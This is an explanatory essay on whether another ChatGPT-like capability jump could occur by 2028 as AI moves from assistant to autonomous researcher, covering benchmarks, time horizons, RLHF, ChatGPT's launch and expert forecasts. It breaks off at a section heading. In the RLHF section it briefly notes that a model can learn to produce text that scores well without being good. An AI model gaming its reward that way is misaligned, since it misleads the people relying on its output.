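# The chance of another ChatGPT-like jump within one to two years, as AI moves from assistant to independent researcher

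## What would count as another jump like ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. It answers questions and writes text or computer code on request, and its release made many people feel that artificial intelligence (AI) had changed overnight. Four years later, people mostly use such systems as assistants, asking for a short piece of work and then deciding what to do with the result. The question is whether a comparable jump could happen within one to two years, this time because AI starts to do original research with little human direction. Counted from December 2026, that period ends between December 2027 and December 2028.

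Some people close to the industry have given dates within the one-to-two-year window. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) keeps that date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and admits that he would not have believed this a short while earlier. A company's target and an essayist's recent change of mind are weak evidence about what will happen, but they are reason enough to define what would count as another jump.

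### How developers build the systems

These systems are language models, programs that predict how a text continues. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code.

Developers track this stage with log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss: the average prediction error per token on text that the model has not seen. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probability p<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually came in position i, then

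$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower log-perplexity is better. At a log-perplexity of 1, the model gives the right token a probability of about 37 percent, as a geometric mean over the text, and at 0.7 it gives about 50 percent. Nobody expects a model to reach zero, which would require perfect prediction of everything people write, but the lowest achievable value is unknown.

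After pretraining comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Developers train reasoning models in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. He also concedes that reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity at all. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks log-perplexity therefore misses at least half the picture.

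An agent is a model plus software, called the scaffold, that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after each reply, an agent can work for hours, editing files and running experiments. Any AI that did research on its own would almost certainly be an agent or a group of them.

### Four meanings of "jump"

A capability jump is a large change in what AI can do within a short time. This definition is loose and covers at least four kinds of event.

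**Public surprise** happens when many people learn at once of abilities that may have existed for some time. If a company uses a strong model internally for six months and then releases it to everyone, the public learns in a day of an ability that is already six months old. ChatGPT's release is the usual example, however much or little new ability it involved.

**A threshold effect** is a sudden change in usefulness, or in a test score, that occurs when gradual improvement passes a critical level. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought he saw one in two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He described them as incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. This is one experienced user's impression, and he presents it as one.

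**A trend break** is a single advance worth much more progress than the earlier rate would have given in the same time. The research group AI Impacts, which has looked for such breaks across the history of technology, gives computer chess as an illustration. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the record rating of chess programs rises fairly steadily until 2007 and then gains a bit more than five years' worth of progress at once. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

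**Acceleration** is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, without any single large step. If the best models had been gaining 15 points a year on some index and gained 25 a year from then on, progress would have accelerated even if no individual release looked unusual. Most people have in mind a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. AI Impacts doesn't call this a discontinuity, since each step would be only slightly faster than the last, but it grants that a loop that sped up enough would look much like one to people living through it.

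An advance can meet one of these tests without meeting another. The model released on a Tuesday surprises everyone but breaks no trend. The chess advance of 2007 broke a trend, but a computer had beaten the world champion ten years before, so people outside computer chess had little reason to notice. The coding models Willison describes crossed a threshold that mattered to programmers, but he says they improved in small steps. Acceleration may be the easiest to miss, because people adjust to each new release and few track progress over time.

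Progress can be continuous and still very fast, so a prediction of "no discontinuity" doesn't rule out major changes within two years. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. The essay points out that the length of that gap isn't part of the definition of continuous progress. Progress is still continuous if the stages arrive in order but only months apart.

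### Yardsticks, and the size of a trend break

Finding a break in a trend requires measuring the trend. The basic tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer shows which is better.

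Benchmarks also exaggerate gains in the middle of their range. When Epoch AI plots scores on a benchmark against models' general ability, it fits an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero and 100 percent and steep in between. On the steep part, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Because of this threshold effect in the test, a chart of one benchmark can show a dramatic leap when the underlying improvement was ordinary.

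The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid both problems. According to Epoch AI, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks and infers how hard each one is by comparing models that have taken several of them. A model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder tests. Individual scores have no meaning by themselves, because Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores and changes in slope are meaningful, because a gain of 10 points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

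The other widely used yardstick is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent (or 80 percent, for a stricter version). The 50 percent is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon,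 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

With a yardstick in hand, sizing a trend break is simple arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts the new progress into years at the old rate and subtracts the years that really passed:

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{progress since the last point}}{\text{previous progress per year}} - \text{years since the last point}$$

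In its worked example, a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The same calculation works for AI. On an index that rises 15 points a year, a 15-point step is a one-year jump. If the step came three months after the previous record, the strict figure would be nine months, because a quarter of a year's progress was expected anyway. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still holds, 15 points would mean three doublings, or tasks eight times as long.

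AI Impacts reports only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, and calls them large at a hundred years. The ten-year threshold suits a history of ship sizes, but on the index above it would mean a single step of 150 points, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model could transform half the economy without meeting it. For a window of one to two years, a year's worth of progress in one release seems a more useful threshold. This is a choice, though, and choosing six months or three years would change the count.

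Some of AI Impacts' other rules matter more than the arithmetic. Catching up does not count, so if a measure stalls for a long time and then suddenly gains all the progress it would have made at the old rate, the size of the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of something, because going from none to one is infinitely many years of progress by this formula. The first theorem that an AI proves with no human help would be a step of this kind. It might be historic, but calling it a trend break would require a broader measure that had already been moving, such as the difficulty of the problems that AI can solve.

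AI Impacts also has a rule for telling a trend break from an acceleration. After one unusually large step, it keeps the old rate as its best guess; after two in a row, it starts a new, steeper trend. So in the first months after a big release, nobody can say which of the two has happened. Statistical methods do not remove this difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper behind the ECI, looks for a single date at which the rate changed, and acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

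Noise also limits how small a jump can be detected. METR (2026) puts the uncertainty in its horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. If horizons were doubling every six months, a model that looked six months ahead of the trend might actually be on it. Comparisons between two models are somewhat less uncertain, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

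### From assistant to independent researcher

A move from assistant to independent researcher might make the next jump feel like the last one. An assistant does short pieces of work on request while a person directs and checks it. An independent researcher, as used here, chooses its approach, works for days or longer and produces a new, correct result with little human direction. What OpenAI calls a research intern falls between the two. OpenAI defines it as a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

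In an April 2026 podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Pachocki distinguished the intern from the full researcher by how long the system works mostly on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern can take a particular idea for improving a model, or for running an evaluation differently, and carry it out. A full researcher could start from "go solve alignment", the whole problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Who checks the result should be a third test.

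| | Assistant | Research intern | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of work | Short pieces | Tasks worth a few days of a skilled person's time | Days or longer on its own |
| Instructions | A specific request | A well-defined task or a particular idea | A goal or an open problem |
| Who checks | The person who asked, piece by piece | Researchers, who judge which results to pursue | The system along the way; people at the end |

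Long tasks tend to be vague even when the goal is precise, for a reason Pachocki gives in the same interview. If a mathematics problem needs a year of work, everyone may agree on what a solution would look like, but it is unclear what to do on the first day. Some tasks are only long or only vague, however. A system that spends three days on a detailed list of experiments is still doing an intern's work, and one that solves an open problem in two hours has handled a vague instruction but hasn't shown that it can sustain a project.

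Checking has its own row because unsupervised work is of little use if a person has to redo it to find the mistakes. The difficulty of checking varies by field. Pachocki says it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written good software. In medicine, the check may be an experiment that takes months. An AI could therefore count as an independent researcher in mathematics well before it does in other fields. Pachocki also links the need for supervision to a project's size, saying in The Transcript Desk's edited text of the interview that anyone building something larger with an intern still needs an overall vision of which pieces fit together.

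A system could pass the tests even if people set its goals. OpenAI's plan for 2028, as Pachocki described it in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, is a system of many agents that tackles complex problems across several sciences while people stay in charge and choose the aims. A human professor whose funder picks the topic is still an independent researcher by most standards, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to AI.

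A system's time horizon is not enough to place it on this scale. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works unattended, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's "few days" for the intern is also human time, whereas Pachocki's test concerns the system's own running time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which puts them at the easy end of the table's other two rows. METR compares the work to what a new hire or a freelance contractor with little background could do. A model could reach a horizon of a full week on METR's software tasks and still be an intern, because someone else had written the assignments and built the tests that scored them. Horizons also vary between fields, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating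 a computer by sight.

The change from assistant to independent researcher doesn't determine which kind of jump it would be. Pachocki said in an April interview that he expected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to evolve fairly continually toward more autonomy and longer runs. If he is right, the first independent researcher could arrive when steady progress crosses a threshold, and it could still astonish people who hadn't looked closely at AI since it was drafting their emails.

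## Was ChatGPT a jump in capability or in public attention?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most of its technology had existed for some time. Gary Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, traces it to the transformer, a neural network design that Google developed in 2017. OpenAI used that design for its first GPT model in June 2018 and kept scaling it up. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and received glowing articles that year.

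Few people outside the industry used GPT-3, though. OpenAI offered it through an API (application programming interface), which lets programmers connect a model to their own software, and for a long time users had to join a waitlist. The model was also awkward to use, because pretraining had taught it only to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives the example of a French prompt that asks for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. Instead of writing the story, GPT-3 replied with several more story assignments, as if it were continuing a page of writing exercises.

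The same OpenAI team retrained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT, which wrote the story when given the French prompt. OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022. It finished training a model in a newer series, GPT-3.5, early that year, according to its launch post for ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). The name GPT-3.5 was new to the public when ChatGPT appeared, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). But Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

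### How feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant

OpenAI made both InstructGPT and ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors first wrote good replies to prompts, some from API users and some they had written themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such replies. The model still predicted the next token, but it had now learned to predict the text of helpful answers.

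The next step was to collect comparisons. The model wrote between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so one prompt produced many judgements. The team used these to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. If the preferred reply in a pair scores r<sub>w</sub> and the other scores r<sub>l</sub>, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would make that choice is

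$$P(\text{prefers } w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

After that came the reinforcement learning. The model wrote replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody had to read these replies, which is why a small team of contractors could shape the behaviour of a very large model. The risk is that the model learns to produce text that scores well without being any good. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had learned from the examples. For a prompt x and a reply y, training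 maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{examples}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the score, the two π terms are the probabilities that the new model and the example-trained model give to that reply, and β sets how heavily the new model is penalized for drifting from the example-trained one. The team also mixed in some ordinary pretraining so that the model would not lose other skills.

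The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's replies 71 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

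But feedback training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading and translation, and mixing in pretraining data recovered much of the loss but not all of it. InstructGPT did make up fewer facts than GPT-3 (21 percent of the time against 41 percent, on tasks such as summarising a given text), so the improvement was not only in tone. Still, the example shows that a model can become far more useful to people while its scores on many benchmarks barely change or even fall.

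For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied the same method to conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it rewrote as dialogue. The trainers also ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect.

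OpenAI illustrated the difference with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT's answer stated that he had died in 1506, then described what he might have thought. OpenAI chose this example itself, and in the same post it warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and might fail on a question but answer it correctly after a slight rephrasing.

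### The launch, and what OpenAI expected

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that anyone could sign up for. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) lists some of its uses in the first 24 hours. A software executive had it debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, a dermatologist tried medical questions, and many students had it do their homework.

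OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many people came back. The more famous figure of 100 million users in January 2023 is less certain, because it did not come from OpenAI and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) attributes it only to "some estimates". If the true number was half that, use would still have grown about fiftyfold in under two months, so the doubt hardly affects whether the public noticed. Later figures are hard to compare because they count different things. IBM (2024) gives more than 200 million weekly users in November 2024, and Willison (2025) gives 800 million monthly users a year later.

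Hardly anyone inside OpenAI expected this. Willison (2023) quotes an account that says the launch was so quiet that many employees didn't realise it had happened. According to one employee, some colleagues who did know had bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, which was too low by a factor of about ten. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected roughly a tenth as much of everything, including the hype.

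The project had nearly ended before that. Brockman told Kahn that early testers hadn't taken to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, partly because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, had trouble with those too, and returned to ChatGPT almost as a last resort. In a Forbes interview that Willison quotes, Brockman said of the staff, "None of us were that enamored by it".

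Others remember the private test more favorably. Fedus said it had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also recalled positive impressions among the testers. All of these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when an accidental hit made a good story, so the details deserve some caution. But even Fedus and Schulman said the scale of the success surprised them. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested to Heaven that this was because people who work with these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else.

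Szymon Sidor, an OpenAI researcher, was more surprised by GPT-4, the model that followed in 2023, than by the ChatGPT launch that drew the public's attention. In OpenAI's podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), he recalled that for his own purposes ChatGPT had felt like "maybe slightly better Google". GPT-4 sometimes said things he hadn't expected, and he called it his personal AGI moment. He still did not find ChatGPT very useful until the release of deep research, a later tool that he said rarely made things up.

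### How far AI researchers changed their minds

Two AI Impacts surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, are the best available measure of how much experts' expectations moved. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) ran from June to August 2022 and reused nearly all the questions from a 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the next survey, from October 2023.

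AI Impacts mainly asked about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider only whether the technology would be possible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

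| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August 2022 | October 2023 |
| Who received it | Researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences | Researchers who had published at any of six leading venues, including those two |
| Responses | 738 (17 percent) | 2,778 (15 percent) |
| 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
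| 50 percent chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by a single year. (The first report of the 2022 result, which Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, passed on, gave 2059. AI Impacts later restated it as 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.)

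ChatGPT may not account for the whole 13-year shift, because much else happened between the surveys. GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude all came out in that period, and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts ran no survey between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so nobody can separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of what followed.

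The wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences. The wording of the questions matters more. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and half gave the chance by a given year. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second, a gap larger than the whole shift between the surveys. But even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so wording alone can't explain the shift.

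Forecasts for specific abilities moved far less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 narrower tasks. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. If researchers had mainly learned from ChatGPT and its successors that particular abilities were closer than they had thought, these dates would probably have moved more. The larger shift looks more like a change of mood about the distant future. However, researchers already expected most of these tasks fairly soon, so the dates had less room to move earlier. A task expected in eight years, for example, can't move forward by 13.

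After a year of impressive chatbots, the 2023 respondents still thought AI was a long way from doing original research independently. They gave AI an even chance of writing a high-quality machine-learning paper within about 19 years, and of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within about 22 years.

### A better product, or a threshold for conversation?

The people who built ChatGPT mostly described it as a better product. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, and that ChatGPT was easier to access and use. Leike agreed that it wasn't a fundamentally more capable model. If they are right, the release did not break the trend in capability. Developers had also been able to use nearly the same ability for months during the year before the release, and the wider public did not react, so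 ability alone was not enough to attract public attention.

But a good interface might not have been enough either. Nobody offered the original GPT-3 in a free chat window in 2020, and there are reasons to think it would have disappointed people. When asked for a story, GPT-3 responded with more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a short piece of code was for, it gave a proper answer only about half of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Fedus said he knew ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. The most likely difference between those attempts and ChatGPT is that GPT-3.5 with feedback training had become good enough to keep a conversation going without careful prompting.

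Users' accounts fit this. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, later told the company that he was designing a programming language a few weeks after ChatGPT's release when he realised he was having a proper conversation about it and had found a collaborator. Rival laboratories also had conversational models in 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentions Sparrow, which DeepMind had also trained with human feedback but decided not to release, and LaMDA, which Google was making available in a test environment. When several laboratories build similar systems at about the same time, the underlying technology has probably reached a useful level for all of them.

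Most plausibly, capability crossed a threshold and the public surprise came some months later. Gradual improvement made fluent conversation usable at some point between GPT-3 and the feedback-trained GPT-3.5, and most people found out at the end of November 2022. In the meantime, the ability was what researchers call a capability overhang, meaning that a model or method already made it possible but nobody had yet drawn it out or used it. The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence for the surprise because it consists of preference ratings and personal impressions. Nobody had a measure of conversation quality that could have shown where the threshold was.

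The release may also have helped AI progress speed up afterwards. Google reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to put as much as $10 billion into OpenAI, and investors rushed in. More money and rivals could speed up progress for years, but that would be a result of the attention ChatGPT received rather than the model's capability.

### What did not follow

The reaction to ChatGPT was a poor guide to the three years that followed, which Marcus reviewed on its anniversary in November 2025. He recalls predictions that AGI would arrive by 2025, that every worker would become ten times as productive and that one person would soon run a billion-dollar company. None of these had come true. Some studies found productivity gains of 30 percent, but one prominent study found that AI made programmers slower. Use at work had also spread slowly. A tracker he cites found that 12.1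 percent of working-age American adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6 percent did a year later.

Marcus also made seven predictions about GPT-4 in December 2022, before it came out, including that it would still invent facts, make foolish mistakes and reason unreliably. He argues that these held for GPT-4 and every model since, and he calls ChatGPT "a trillion dollar experiment that has failed". But he concedes that GPT-5 was more impressive than the original and that the newer models were more useful.

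His verdict depends heavily on the standard he applies. A product with hundreds of millions of users is hard to call a failure, even if it missed the wildest forecasts of 2023. The mathematics results of 2026, which came after he wrote, also weaken his remarks on reasoning. But his point that a striking demonstration doesn't make a system dependable still holds. Altman said much the same in January 2023, when he called such systems "impressive but not robust" and warned that the weaknesses show by the hundredth try, so people who judged ChatGPT by their first evening with it were seeing it at its best.

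### Why people felt it

Unlike the models before it, ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, and a person could type a request in ordinary language and get an answer in about a second. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 and InstructGPT to developers, DeepMind had not released Sparrow, and Google was still testing LaMDA.

People could also judge the results of their requests for themselves. A food blogger can tell whether a recipe makes sense, and anyone who has watched Seinfeld can tell whether a script sounds like the show, without trusting a benchmark or a company's announcement. If a model had improved by the same amount at something only specialists can check, most people would have heard about it only in the news, if at all.

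These conditions are an inference from comparing ChatGPT with systems of similar capability. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI did not know why the chatbot had spread so fast, and the training for dialogue changed at the same time as the access, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the early testers' experience suggests that open access mattered. They had a chatbot that answered at once, and by Brockman's account they didn't know what to say to it. After the launch, Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots of other people's conversations, and anyone who saw one could try the same prompt right away.

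## Why might people who are used to AI assistants be surprised again?

Since ChatGPT's release, hundreds of millions of people have got used to AI as an assistant. In *Jakub and Szymon*, a tribute to two of his researchers, Altman wrote that ChatGPT does "amazing things that we take for granted". Being used to AI could make another shock less likely, because people who have watched it improve for four years expect it to keep improving. It could also make one more likely, if people are used to AI as a helper and the next system works alone.

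The adaptation argument is the case for another shock:

1. People judge AI by what they ask it to do.
2. They mostly ask for short pieces of work, which they check as they go.
3. Meanwhile AI gets better at long, unsupervised work, and people who never ask for such work don't see the improvement.
4. Once nobody has to supervise the system, it can do a different kind of job, such as running a research project.
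5. People then meet original work from something they had filed away as a helper, and many are surprised.

This argument is only about public surprise, so it could hold even if AI ability had risen smoothly for years. People would compare the new system with the last thing they asked a chatbot to do, and few know what last month's best model could do.

### Where the argument comes from

These five steps are a reconstruction from remarks that AI researchers and executives have made since 2025. The idea of a move from assistant to researcher comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In May 2025 he told Nature that the next major step was AI that could deliver commercial results and do research autonomously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. He called this the closest thing to what he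 had once "emotionally thought of as AGI". He expected substantial progress in autonomous AI research by the end of the decade, and thought AI might write software almost autonomously within the year.

That August, he said on OpenAI's podcast that people associate new ideas with human ingenuity, so they find it hard to take in that a big computer could produce most of them. He thought this was "not that far away".

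He gave a shorter window in a Polish interview, This is IT's *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (September 2025). He contrasted models that are "nice to talk to" with models that are better than people, and said a company could run many copies of the latter on a cluster of chips and have, in effect, a research laboratory. He said the next step was AI that could build useful programs, write books, or do research and discover new things. He expected to see it before the end of the following year, which means 2026 if he was speaking in 2025. The forecast is easy to meet as worded, though, because useful programs alone would be enough.

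More predictions followed that autumn and winter. The Information reported Pachocki's prediction that OpenAI would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's Kevin Weil made the prediction in the title of The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. An OpenAI post quoted in Medindia's *When AI Thinks Like Scientists* described existing systems as closer to 80 percent than 20 percent of the way to an AI researcher, and promised "soon" systems that could do tasks that take a person days or weeks.

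Someone who used Pachocki's interviews up to September 2025 to predict a shock within one to two years would have expected it between September 2026 and September 2027. Part of that window has passed. It is reasonable to restart the count once, from December 2026, but if it restarts every year, the prediction can never be proven wrong.

### What people ask AI to do

The best-known statement that most people underrate AI is *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which Matt Shumer wrote for friends and family who don't work in technology. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite. He thinks most people make the mistake of asking AI quick questions, as if it were Google, and that most use the free versions, which he puts more than a year behind the paid ones. A lawyer friend of his keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, while the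 managing partner of a larger firm uses it for hours every day and compares it to having a team of associates on call.

Shumer calls the gap between public perception and reality "enormous", but he gives no figures. A survey that asked people what AI can do and compared their answers with test results would be much better evidence than the examples of two lawyers.

Shumer's critics unintentionally support him on this point. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, call his essay irresponsible and want people to celebrate AI as a tool for everyone. Their examples include a journalist who has ChatGPT format her newsletters and edit her social media videos, a hospital system that uses AI to pick out urgent patient messages, and a father who used Google's Gemini to learn about his son's illness and find experts. Chilson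 and Frazier call the father's research life-saving, but in each case AI assists people with their own projects. If two enthusiasts writing in 2026 chose such examples, the public plausibly also pictures AI as an assistant.

Some people try longer tasks and give up on them. Pachocki's interviewer in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* described users who attempt a task of a hundred steps, watch the model fail, and conclude that success is a lifetime away. He said researchers tend to expect such tasks to be solved within a year or two. A failed attempt may mislead people more than no attempt, because it gives them first-hand evidence that goes out of date without their noticing. Shumer grants that people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 were right at the time.

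Even experts' beliefs can lag. The mathematics results of 2026 already make the theorem-proving forecast that Grace and colleagues collected in 2023 look slow.

However, people judge AI by what they read about it as well as by what they ask of it. Shumer's essay had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, and Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* later put the figure above 70 million. A view may last only a second, so far fewer people will have read all 5,000 words. Still, a warning that spreads this widely reduces the surprise it predicts.

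People who read about AI's progress in the news may still expect a chatbot, though. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with Pachocki's predecessor Ilya Sutskever, one speaker says that people get used to things "pretty fast". The same speaker adds that, so far, most people feel the AI boom only through headlines about companies announcing huge sums.

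### Ability that grows out of sight

Shumer's main evidence that AI is now more than an assistant is his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, then opens the app, clicks through it and makes its own revisions before reporting that the app is ready. A couple of months earlier, he was still going back and forth with the AI and correcting its work. In the longer version of the essay, which Business Today quotes, he dates the turning point to 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

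Pavón objects that all of this is one man's testimony, and Shumer has reasons to be impressed, since he sells AI software and invests in AI companies. He also reports work that needs "no corrections" but says a few lines later that the app is "usually" perfect. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to stop checking the work.

But Chilson and Frazier, who reject nearly everything else he says, agree that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed. (They are advocates of AI, so this is a smaller concession than it would be from a sceptic.) Willison had reported a similar change in his own coding a little earlier, with the models of late 2025. Pachocki used to type all his code by hand and avoided even autocomplete. According to The Decoder, he now has AI do experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but he still wouldn't let it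 design a complex system.

These accounts all come from people who work with software. They make it likely that programmers have already had the experience the adaptation argument describes, going within months from correcting an AI assistant to being able to let it work alone. Shumer thinks lawyers, accountants and doctors will go through the same thing next. That would require the AI's abilities to carry over to work that a computer can't test by clicking through it.

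Shumer insists that the new models are not incremental improvements, yet he compares the change to noticing that rising water has reached your chest. That comparison describes a threshold effect, in which the water rose at its usual speed and he noticed it late.

People missed most of the improvement he describes only out of habit, since anyone could have seen it for $20 a month. Some abilities are harder to see because companies develop them well before they sell them. Pachocki said in April 2026 that most of OpenAI's research was aimed at what comes next and had grown increasingly separate from ChatGPT. He also expects AI's most important work to bypass ordinary users. On OpenAI's podcast, he predicted that companies would soon use far more computing power on a problem than any user would buy, to produce technology useful to many people. Someone who only chats with the same model would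 not know it could do this.

### How withholding a model changes the surprise

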